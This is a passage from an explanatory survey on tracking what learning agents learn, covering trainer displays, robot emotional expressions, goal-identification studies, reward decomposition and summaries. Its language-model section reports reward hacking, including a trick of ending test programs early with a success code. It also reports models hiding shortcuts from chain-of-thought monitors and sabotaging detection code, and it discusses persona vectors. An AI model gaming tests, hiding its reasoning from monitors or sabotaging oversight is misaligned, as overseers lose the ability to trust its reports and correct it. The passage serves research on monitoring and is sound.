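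The differences in final score were not significant. The one-tailed p-values were 0.27 for the performance group and 0.24 for the uncertainty group, so if the graphs had no effect, gaps at least this large in the same direction would still appear in about a quarter of such experiments. The groups ranked in the same order throughout training, but this adds little evidence because each group's curve follows the same agents. Li and colleagues write that performance rose only with the performance graph, but these figures are too weak to support that claim.

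The firmer result is that nearly four times as much feedback did not produce a detectably better agent. One reason may be that the agents made all their progress in about the first 600 moves, while some people kept training them for up to 20,000.

### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a maxim from management research, "you get what you measure". People who see a number tend to work on that number and neglect other aims. Trainers who saw the number of lines cleared tried to raise it, and those who saw the agent's uncertainty tried to lower it, which they could do by pressing any key.

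The researchers compared the boards on which each group gave feedback. They reduced the 46 features to the two combinations that explained the most variation. The first was roughly the height of the stack, and the second was whether the stack had a hump or a dip in the middle. For the first 300 moves, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a hump. Some people in this group kept to a narrower range, and their agents did better.

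The researchers then simulated a distracted trainer. They took the control group's records and assumed that a trainer who gave no feedback on a move had judged it neutral. With probability ε, they added a random approval or disapproval to each of these moves, then trained new agents on the altered records. As ε increased, uncertainty fell and the agents played worse. At 25%, uncertainty and performance were both close to those of the real uncertainty group.

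An ε of 25% fitted the uncertainty for the first 400 moves, but 50% fitted better afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows that distraction could have produced the low scores, but not that it did, because the researchers chose ε to fit the data. Also, a control trainer who pressed nothing may have been looking away rather than judging the move neutral.

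In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (a correlation of −0.73), perhaps because they were keener to relieve the agent's apparent confusion. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, and this one would no longer be significant after correcting for that number.

### Turning temporal-difference errors into emotions

Bar graphs suit a computer game, but a robot in someone's home has a body, and people already read bodies. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, proposed that a learning robot should display its temporal-difference errors as emotions:

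- Joy is a positive error: things have just gone better than the robot's estimates implied.
- Distress is a negative error.
- Hope is a positive error that the robot finds when it simulates what may happen next.
- Fear is a negative error found in the same way.

The calculations labeled hope and fear therefore require a model of the environment, while those labeled joy and distress need only the ordinary learning update.

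The proposal addresses the difficulty of telling from the outside why a robot is doing something useless. It may be exploring, in which case its owner should leave it alone, or acting on a bad estimate, in which case the owner should correct it. Broekens and Chetouani imagine a new household robot wandering round a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it away. If the robot looked joyful in the bedroom and distressed when led away, the owner would realise that it was learning the layout. In this story the joy comes from an extra reward for reducing uncertainty, so a robot without such a reward might show little joy while exploring.

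Wiewiora's two Q-learning agents had different values but made the same updates, so faces driven by their temporal-difference errors would match. This is one advantage of showing the error rather than the value estimate.

However, the errors shrink as the estimates become accurate, so a robot shows a neutral face when it succeeds at a task it has mastered or fails at one where it has learned to expect failure. A pilot study by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, used nearly the opposite code. Its robot, which had to guess a secret pair of coloured balls, displayed strong hope when the errors had settled near zero and fear when they were changing a lot. An observer who knew only one of these codes would misread a robot that used the other.

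In the 28-person pilot, about three-quarters of those who saw these signals thought the robot had learned from their feedback, compared with half of those who saw only its reactions to their ratings. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

Broekens and Chetouani did not test their proposal on users, and they list problems with it. Joy may not be the best expression for learning that is going well, and people might understand a long run of negative errors better as frustration. It is also unclear how strongly or for how long a face should show an error that lasts a single step.

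### Robots with faces, gestures and voices

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) tried the idea on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot had to learn to point at balls on a table in a set order, and 23 people rated its choices from −100 to +100 with a joystick. Each person taught it in two sessions. In the mechanical session, the robot only pointed. In the other, its face changed with the temporal-difference error, and its movements showed how certain it was. It looked at the ball and then pointed when it was certain, but first moved its hand about in the air when it was uncertain.

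In the mechanical session, people began to give feedback about halfway through the pointing movement. In the expressive session, they began when the robot looked at the ball, before it pointed. They also rated the expressive robot as more likeable, lifelike and capable of joy.

However, people gave negative feedback while the robot's hand hovered in hesitation, even when it went on to choose the right ball. Because this feedback was the reward, showing uncertainty added a small penalty to the training data for correct choices. *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the work, reports that showing uncertainty through movement sometimes led people to misinterpret what the robot was doing. It also identifies a reliable period for recording feedback, which offers a way to exclude these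 signals.

The robot's movement revealed its state better than its face did. Its gaze was good at showing what it would choose next, but that is not evidence that people understood the robot's temporal-difference errors. According to the 2022 pilot's account of the iCub work, people took the facial expressions for reactions to their feedback.

*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) reports a stricter comparison, run in Delft with 61 people and NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot asked for a colour, the person named red, green or blue, and the robot lit up its eyes. The person then told it whether the colour was right. One group taught a robot that showed no emotions. The second group's robot showed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases such as "Hooray". The third group's robot also named the colour it was hopeful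 or fearful about.

The robot showed joy only if the error was above 0.2 and distress only if it was below −0.2, so that it would stop showing emotion once it had nearly finished learning. In the earlier worked example of an update, the error was 0.22 on the first pass and 0.198 on the second. This robot would have shown joy on the first pass and nothing on the second, although it learned almost as much on the second.

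The displays made no significant difference to how quickly the robot learned or to which colours people chose to teach. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people rated the robot with emotions as more novel than the one without (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that on simple tasks such expressions "do not help nor hurt". That conclusion is a little too strong, because groups of about 20 people can reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

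Their explanation of the result is probably more useful than the result itself. The task was so easy to follow that the emotions added little. The display also gave the teacher no reason to act differently, because the teacher had to teach all three colours, including red, even if the robot showed fear of it. The teacher chose every colour, so the robot never did anything on its own that a person might want to stop. They recommend harder tasks, more independence for the robot, and emotional displays that show people how to improve what it does.

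A robot may convey its learning progress better through speech than through facial expressions. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had 108 people watch a robot head learn to move two cubes between pillars. The robot reported its temporal-difference errors in speech ("I am getting better"), facial expressions or a mixture of both. People pressed a stop button when they thought it had learned the task. Those who heard speech pressed it earlier than those who saw faces (p = 0.046), which the researchers count as greater transparency. But an early press is a good sign only if the robot has finished learning, and the gap between when the robot learned the task and when people pressed the button did not differ significantly between the groups.

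### Showing demonstrators where the robot was surprised

People can also teach a robot by demonstrating a task. *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), a study from VU Amsterdam, compared how 12 people taught a robot with and without a visual display of its "deviation from expectation", a measure based on the temporal-difference error. The study reports that people gave demonstrations in the areas where the robot failed when they had no display, but concentrated on areas where the deviation was high when they had one.

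The places where results deviate most from the robot's value estimates can differ from the places where it most needs a demonstration. Suppose the robot always drops a cup in one corner of the table. Once its value estimate for that corner has fallen to match, the deviation there is close to zero, even if the robot badly needs a demonstration. In another corner it succeeds half the time, so every attempt turns out better or worse than expected, and the display stays bright. A teacher who followed the display would spend time on the second corner and might never visit the first.

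The researchers then simulated how the two teaching strategies might affect learning and found that the robot's performance depended significantly on how diverse and widespread the demonstrations were. This suggests that a display helps if it leads people to spread out their demonstrations, and could do harm if it draws them all to a few bright spots.

A display can change how people teach a robot even if the robot isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them the robot did not learn, but its gaze or scripted responses made it seem to. People still exaggerated their actions, changed their timing and adapted their demonstrations. A change in how people teach is therefore not evidence that they have understood the robot.

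### Which goal the robot is learning

People can follow a robot's progress quite well without any display. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time and matched the real learning curves, including which robot was ahead at each stage. This supports the Delft researchers' suspicion that an emotional display adds little on an easy task.

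Goals were harder to judge. In earlier interviews, nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in it. Some inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible. They described its behaviour accurately but were wrong about its goal, because the reward did not include safety. An agent trained only to reach the exit would also learn to avoid holes, since falling into one ended the attempt.

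None of the displays in these experiments would have corrected them. Performance graphs above the two warehouse robots would have shown equally high bars. Faces would have made both robots look joyful early in training and neutral later.

If someone moved the green door, the robot that had learned to go north would presumably show distress on reaching the grey door and earning nothing. This would be a useful warning, but it would come after the mistake, and the trainer could not tell from it whether the robot had the wrong goal or had been unlucky.

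An emotional display could even suggest the wrong goal to an observer. A face driven by the CoinRun agent's temporal-difference errors would have shown distress once the agent passed through the end wall. An observer would naturally have concluded that the agent wanted to go back, even though it kept running right.

In the Tetris study, Li and colleagues could have displayed something closer to a goal. The agent always chose the placement with the highest Ĥ, so the screen could have shown its predictions for several placements of the same piece, such as one that keeps the stack flat but leaves a hole and another that avoids the hole but makes the stack uneven. A trainer would then have seen which placement the agent had learned to favour, and could have corrected it if it had misjudged what the trainer approved of.

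*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closest to showing a trainer the learner's state. The robot tells the person which feature of the task it has misunderstood, so the person learns something about the reward it has inferred and can demonstrate that feature. Twelve people gave demonstrations under three conditions, one of which included these explanations. When people focused on the named feature, their behaviour on the other features became less constrained. A robot that learned only from these demonstrations might correct one mistake about the goal and pick up others.

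## Game-playing agents: whether people can identify the goal from an explanation

The interviewers in the frozen-lake study could tell that people had misjudged the agent's goal only because they knew its reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to build a scored test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents on the same game with different rewards, showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions, and asked which goal each agent was pursuing.

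### Why the test has a right answer

Most earlier studies asked people to predict an agent's next action, which is easy to check. But agents are trained to earn reward over a whole episode, and a person can predict the next action without knowing its purpose. Towers and colleagues could check people's answers about goals because they had chosen the goals themselves.

They used Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Each agent learned by deep Q-learning for 10 million steps with one of these rewards:

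- Eat dots: 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: 0.5 for every step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

An answer was correct if it named the reward the agent had trained on. Someone guessing at random among the four rewards would be right 25% of the time.

This scoring assumes that each agent learned the goal its reward described. A person who correctly identified a proxy goal, such as running right in CoinRun, would be marked wrong. The risk is smaller here because the test used the same game as training, but Towers and colleagues saw their agents make some moves that were poor for the agents' goals.

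### Four kinds of explanation

Each question showed a moment from the game with one of these explanations:

- A similar replay is a video of the agent at a similar moment in its training. If a ghost is close by, the clip might show what the agent did when a ghost was that close before.
- A reward forecast is a text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps. For the agent trained to survive, an accurate chart would show 0.5 at every step until it expected to die.
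- A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action, much like the colours in the CoinRun viewer. It might light up a ghost.
- An action description is a sentence giving the next action, such as a move to the left.

Each person answered four questions per method, so there were 400 answers per method. An answer counts as confident in the table if the person chose "confident" or "very confident".

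| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar replay | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the replay. With it, 44 of the 100 people got at least three of their four questions right, while about five would have done so by guessing. But when the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" (46) than the right answer (41). The replay shows behaviour directly, and the study had no group that simply watched the agents play, so it can't show whether choosing a similar moment from training helped.

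The reward forecast's score came mostly from one goal. People identified "lose a life" 50.5% of the time but averaged about 30% on the other goals, probably because "lose a life" was the only one with negative rewards. Towers and colleagues could have removed this clue by training a similar agent with a reward of 1 for dying.

The action description did best on "survive", with 46.5% correct, but people tended to give that answer anyway. They chose it about 32% of the time when the agent had one of the other three goals.

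With the saliency map, people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Knowing what an agent responds to isn't enough to tell whether its goal is to reach that thing or avoid it. For example, an agent has to keep track of the ghosts whether its goal is to survive or to die.

### Confidence and ease

People were confident in more than half of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those confident answers were correct. Confidence predicted accuracy only with the replay, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the action description, only 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct.

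Ease ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. People found the action description nearly as easy to use as the replay, but were 24 points less accurate with it. They rated the reward forecast the hardest to use, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between most of these overall ratings and accuracy.

These figures are based on four questions per person for each method, and some participants said the instructions confused them. Clearer instructions might raise the scores, but they would not necessarily make people's confidence match their accuracy better, since people seem to have had little sense of when they were guessing.

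### Splitting a value by type of reward

None of the four methods showed what an agent expected to gain from each kind of reward. Reward decomposition does this by giving the agent a separate Q-value for each kind. For each action, the agent adds up these Q-values, then takes the action with the highest total.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, used it in a game they built, in which a tank has to attack one of four objects at each turn. Suppose there are only two types of reward, for destroying enemy forts and for damage to friendly forts, and the agent is choosing between two enemy forts:

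| | Destroying enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fort A | +50 | −20 | 30 |
| Attack fort B | +90 | −65 | 25 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers A. The parts, each displayed as a bar on the screen, show that it expects more gains from B but also much larger losses.

Training updates each part with its own type of reward:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s,a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′)]

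Here c is the type of reward and a′ is the action the agent takes next. Say the agent attacks A and destroys it, for a reward of 100. The parts for its next action are +40 and −30, the step size α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The first part becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (100 + 36) = 58.6, and the second becomes 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (0 − 27) = −20.7. They add up to 37.9, the same value an ordinary update of the total would give.

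Yau and colleagues' belief maps also break a Q-value into parts, but their agents never used the maps. Here the agent chooses by the sum of the bars, so the display shows the numbers that determine its choice.

### What the bars taught people

Anderson and colleagues' agent had six types of reward. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Everyone saw the game and the agent's actions. One group also saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas that its designers considered basic, such as attacking enemies and not friends.

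Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for an effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. The group with both explanations did worst at three of the 14 decisions, and the group with neither did best at the same three. People who saw the bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps.

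The bars did help people predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. None of its six reward types covered tanks. At one such decision, 77% of people predicted the agent's choice wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen the bars.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's estimates. Those for friendly damage were often strongly negative even when the agent was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. The agent was trained with SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, and that policy sometimes attacked friends at random. These attacks stopped after training, but the estimates still included them. Someone who read the bars as a plan would have concluded that the agent would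 harm its own side. Only eight people noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

Decomposing the Crafter critic's estimate into one bar per achievement might also have made it easier to see why the estimate fell as the agent's inventory filled. The bar for making a wood pickaxe should drop to about zero once the agent has made one, while the bar for diamonds could stay high.

### Choosing which moments to replay

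Bars explain a single decision, and a supervisor can't examine every decision in a training run. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a way to pick short clips from many games. Their program calculates the importance of each situation from the agent's Q-values:

I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a)

A situation's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. If the four moves in an empty corridor have Q-values of 100, 98, 97 and 95, the importance is 5. If the moves beside a ghost have Q-values of 100, 90, 20 and 10, it is 90. The program runs 50 games and keeps the five most important situations, each with 40 steps of play around it. Since importance depends only on differences within one situation, the kind of shaping bonus that reverses the ranking of two rooms would not change which clips the program chooses, provided the agent's Q-values are accurate.

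Amir and Amir tested the clips on 40 people with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. People saw clips of two agents and chose which one they wanted to play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with the selected clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the least and most trained agents, perhaps because the most trained agent took more risks early on.

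In a second experiment with 48 people, the selected clips again worked better than random ones. A version that avoided showing several similar moments helped people tell the two weakest agents apart. People's confidence again did not reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

Selecting clips by the agent's own Q-values is a weakness for a supervisor following a training run, because early checkpoints have poor Q-values and the program may miss the moments a person would consider important. The clips can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the situations both treat as important and differ greatly elsewhere. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that showing only good or only bad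 moments gave people wrong expectations, while a mix of common and rare situations gave them an accurate idea of an agent's general ability.

Those experiments mostly measured whether people could judge an agent's skill. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could judge its priorities. They trained agents to drive on a simulated highway or play Ms. Pac-Man, then asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some people saw important moments and others saw randomly chosen ones, with or without reward bars. The groups with bars saw still images instead of videos.

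The bars improved accuracy in both the highway game (127 people) and Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without the bars. One highway agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, 55% of people who saw important moments ranked these two rewards correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw random moments. Without bars, 26% ranked them correctly after seeing important moments and 18% after seeing random ones. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

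The comparison favours the bars in one respect, because they display the same Q-values that Septon and colleagues used, along with the agents' actions, to work out each agent's priorities. They relied on these because the size of a reward is a poor guide to an agent's priorities in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent with unweighted rewards concentrated on ordinary dots because there were so many of them, even though each earned the least. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well.

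A written summary can look more informative than it is. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write summaries from text descriptions of 50 episodes of an agent's play. A study of 192 people compared these summaries with selected clips, using three agents in a game about unlocking a door. About three-quarters of the participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how often they matched a summary to the right agent. Some said the text explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model had seen only descriptions of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses.

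### Judging a goal without a list

Supervisors can't rely on feeling that they understand such a display. They could first judge agents with known rewards and record how often they are right at each level of confidence. Towers and colleagues' results suggest that supervisors would have to do this separately for each type of display.

The supervisor's real task is also harder than the test. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study chose from four quite different goals, one of which was always correct, so they could find it by elimination. A supervisor who suspects a proxy goal has to think of the possible goals without a list.

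Answers to open questions show how much people overlook. In Anderson and colleagues' study, only 46 of the 124 descriptions mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of those came from people who had seen the bars. Open questions can still work when the display points to something odd. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, researchers trained an agent to play Breakout with "hint" pixels added to the picture, and it came to depend on them. People who watched ordinary videos mostly said that it was following the ball. With saliency maps, 67.7% said it was attending to the hint pixels. These people identified what the agent was using, which is easier than identifying its goal.

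Reward bars again limit people to a list of goals, because they can show only the types of reward that the designer named. CoinRun has a single reward, so its critic's estimate would be one bar labelled "coin". That bar would be tall even when the agent was beside an end wall with no coin, and no bar would show "keep going right", since that was never a reward.

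## Language models: signals followed through reinforcement learning

A language model learns from reward much as the game-playing agents do. The situation is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. For mathematics and programming tasks, a program usually checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Many current methods train no critic, but supervisors can read the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers.

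### Training without a critic

GRPO, the algorithm that UNIPO draws as rings, makes the model answer the same question several times. Suppose it gives four answers and two are right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. GRPO then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It gives every token in an answer the same weight, even though the steps don't contribute equally. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the example of a proof, where finding the right lemma may matter more than producing words that only make a sentence grammatical. GRPO also reinforces any wrong turn that the model corrected before reaching a right answer.

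A critic could in principle show which steps mattered. As in CoinRun, the value of a half-written solution is in effect a probability of success. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 after a line of algebra would suggest a mistake in that line.

In practice, *VinePPO* (2024) found that the critics PPO trains for mathematical reasoning often misjudged half-written solutions and were barely better than chance at ranking several candidates for the next step. Inaccurate critics still helped Ilyas and colleagues' simulated robots, but *VinePPO* suggests that for language models, weak critics could explain why simpler methods without a critic do about as well as PPO.

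*VinePPO* replaces the critic with trial runs. A half-written solution is just text, so the model can resume from any point in it. To score a step, the model finishes the solution K times from just before the step and K times from just after it. The step's advantage is the success rate from after the step minus the success rate from before it. With K = 3, if one of the three attempts from before the step succeeds and all three from after it do, the advantage is 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67. On several sets of math problems, this method consistently beat both PPO and methods that don't assign credit to steps.

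With so few trial runs, a single step's score is very rough. If the model has a 50% chance of success both before and after a step, the step changed nothing, yet the two sets of three attempts would still give different success rates 69% of the time. One advantage for a supervisor is that the estimate measures what the current model can do, with no lag. Someone studying a checkpoint could run many more than three attempts for a handful of interesting answers.

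Newer work tries to improve the critic instead. *TPPO* (2026) aims to improve credit assignment without extra attempts or supervision. Its critic outputs one number for each token and adds these numbers up on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of success. If the running total is 0 and the next few tokens add 1.1, the estimate rises to 75%, and if the tokens after that subtract 2.2, it falls to 25%. HL-Gauss PPO turns the critic's task into classification, which had already improved value learning outside language models. Better training scores from such methods would not by themselves show that a critic ranks steps well.

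Suppose a model can pass a programming task's tests either by solving the problem or by writing code that tricks the tests into reporting success. Both earn a reward of 1, so even a perfect critic would give both a value near 1. The same limit applied in CoinRun, where the reward did not distinguish the coin from the wall. A critic's estimate might still jump at the line containing the trick, as it did at the yellow-brown shape in CoinRun, and a supervisor could use such jumps to decide which answers to read.

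### Penalising what the model writes

Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. It looks like progress on a reward curve. Murphy's ball-touching footballer is an example of reward hacking.

A model's written reasoning can reveal reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the reasoning another produced while working on programming tasks. This caught reward hacking far better than watching only the second model's actions and answers. The monitor could even be the weaker model, since OpenAI's GPT-4o was able to monitor the more capable o3-mini.

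Subtracting reward whenever such a monitor finds a shortcut may lead the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which the training procedure mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

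Anyone who followed the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The real improvement can be estimated if the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took. Out of 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have mentioned 888 and left out 112. A 61% fall leaves 346 mentioned shortcuts. These are 63.6% of the new total, which is therefore about 545, including about 198 unmentioned ones. On these assumptions, the model took about 45% fewer shortcuts overall but 77% more unmentioned ones. If the percentages are instead shares of all attempts at a task, the total may not have fallen at all, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts still went up.

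The model didn't need any intention to hide for this to happen. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a task, 50 are honest and succeed half the time, 44 take a shortcut and mention it, and six take a shortcut without mentioning it. Shortcuts always pass the tests. A penalty of 1 for mentioning one makes the average rewards 0.5, 0 and 1. The average over all 100 attempts is 0.31, so the advantages are:

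- Honest attempts: 0.5 − 0.31 = +0.19
- Shortcuts that the model mentions: 0 − 0.31 = −0.31
- Shortcuts that it doesn't mention: 1 − 0.31 = +0.69

Training therefore reinforces the unmentioned shortcuts more than anything else, including honest work. They were rare at first, but they become more common because the penalty doesn't apply to them.

Before the penalty, the model's reasoning was evidence about its shortcuts because training didn't depend on what it wrote about them. Afterwards, a drop in mentions could mean that the model cheated less or that it wrote about cheating less. To find out which, a supervisor needs a check that doesn't rely on the reasoning, such as inspecting the submitted code or running tests the model has never seen. The 11.2% also shows that the reasoning was an incomplete record even before the accident.

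Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts from the model's safety report that Google still uses the monitors' findings to harden its training tasks, but avoids using their output as a training signal. If the reasoning reveals a trick that passes the tests, the engineers can fix the tests so that the trick stops earning reward, whether or not the model mentions it.

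Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind. The exposure may have changed the model's reasoning less than Google's penalty did, but it makes the reasoning harder to use as evidence, because a supervisor now has to establish how much it changed.

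Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve text puzzles. In most experiments, the reward included credit for solving the puzzle and a penalty for certain things in the final answer, such as a particular word. The answer depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that avoids the word may lead to answers that avoid it too. Training then reinforces that reasoning, even though the penalty applied only to the answer.

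### When a model learned to cheat its tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the cheating. They gave a model written descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training and that could be cheated. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means success, before any test could fail.

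They tracked how often the model cheated on its training tasks and how it did on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. These tests covered cooperating with people who had harmful aims, sabotaging work, and pretending to be better aligned than it was, none of which earned reward in training.

The scores on the unrelated tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. By the end of the run, when the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the code 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while having other aims.

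The cheating was reward hacking, since the tests rewarded it. The sabotage is closer to goal misgeneralization, because in new situations the model competently pursued goals that training had never rewarded. The rate of cheating may therefore be an early warning of behavior that is harder to measure. It also takes much less work to track, because every training episode provides a sample.

The choice of tests would also have affected what a supervisor saw. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, Anthropic's model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. A supervisor who tracked only chat scores across checkpoints would have seen the problem appear and then disappear, even though it continued in the tasks where the model acted on its own.

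Three measures reduced the spread of misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the other misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from what cheating meant in context. If so, two runs with the same rate of cheating could produce very different models, and monitoring the rate alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

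A later attempt to repeat the result supports this caution. The forum post *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only* describes how Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tried it in 2026 with openly available models of four sizes. Their models learned to cheat consistently. Some tests, such as whether a model would disrupt a monitor or blame a colleague, also found other misbehaviour, but not reliably across models or runs. The two studies used different models and programming tasks, so the difference in results has several possible causes. For now, a jump in cheating is a reason to run the other tests, but it doesn't predict their results.

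Finished models still differ a lot in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and several other companies' models were above 10%. An agent that works all day and meets 50 chances to cheat would cheat about twice a day at 4.1%, and once every two and a half days at 0.8%.

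### Tracking a trait inside the network

The tests in Anthropic's study relied on the model misbehaving where someone could see it. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are instead used to look for changes in the model's character in the network's activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they work.

The method starts with a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as "flatters the user". From this description, an automated procedure gets the model to produce one set of responses that show the trait and another set that don't. It records the network's activity during each set and averages it. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

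v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

In a network with only two activations, the averages might be (4, 2) with the trait and (1, −2) without it, so their difference v is (3, 4). A researcher scores any activity h by computing (h·v)/|v|, which is how far h lies in the direction of v. The average with the trait scores 4 and the average without it scores −1. If an early checkpoint's average activity on a fixed set of questions is (1, −1), it scores −0.2. If a later checkpoint's average on the same questions is (2, 1), it scores 2, so the model has moved about halfway towards the flattering responses.

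Chen and colleagues trained models on various sets of example texts, then compared how far each model's activity had shifted along the vector for a trait with how strongly the model showed that trait. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. These models learned by imitating examples, so the match may not be as close during reinforcement learning.

Like the Sokoban probes, the vectors can also be used to edit a network's activity. Adding a multiple of v to the activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The textbook describes later work in which researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and found that they could be added together to control several traits at once.

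As with the CoinRun features, a vector extracted at the start of training might mean something slightly different by the end, so a supervisor should probably extract it again periodically and check that the old and new directions agree.

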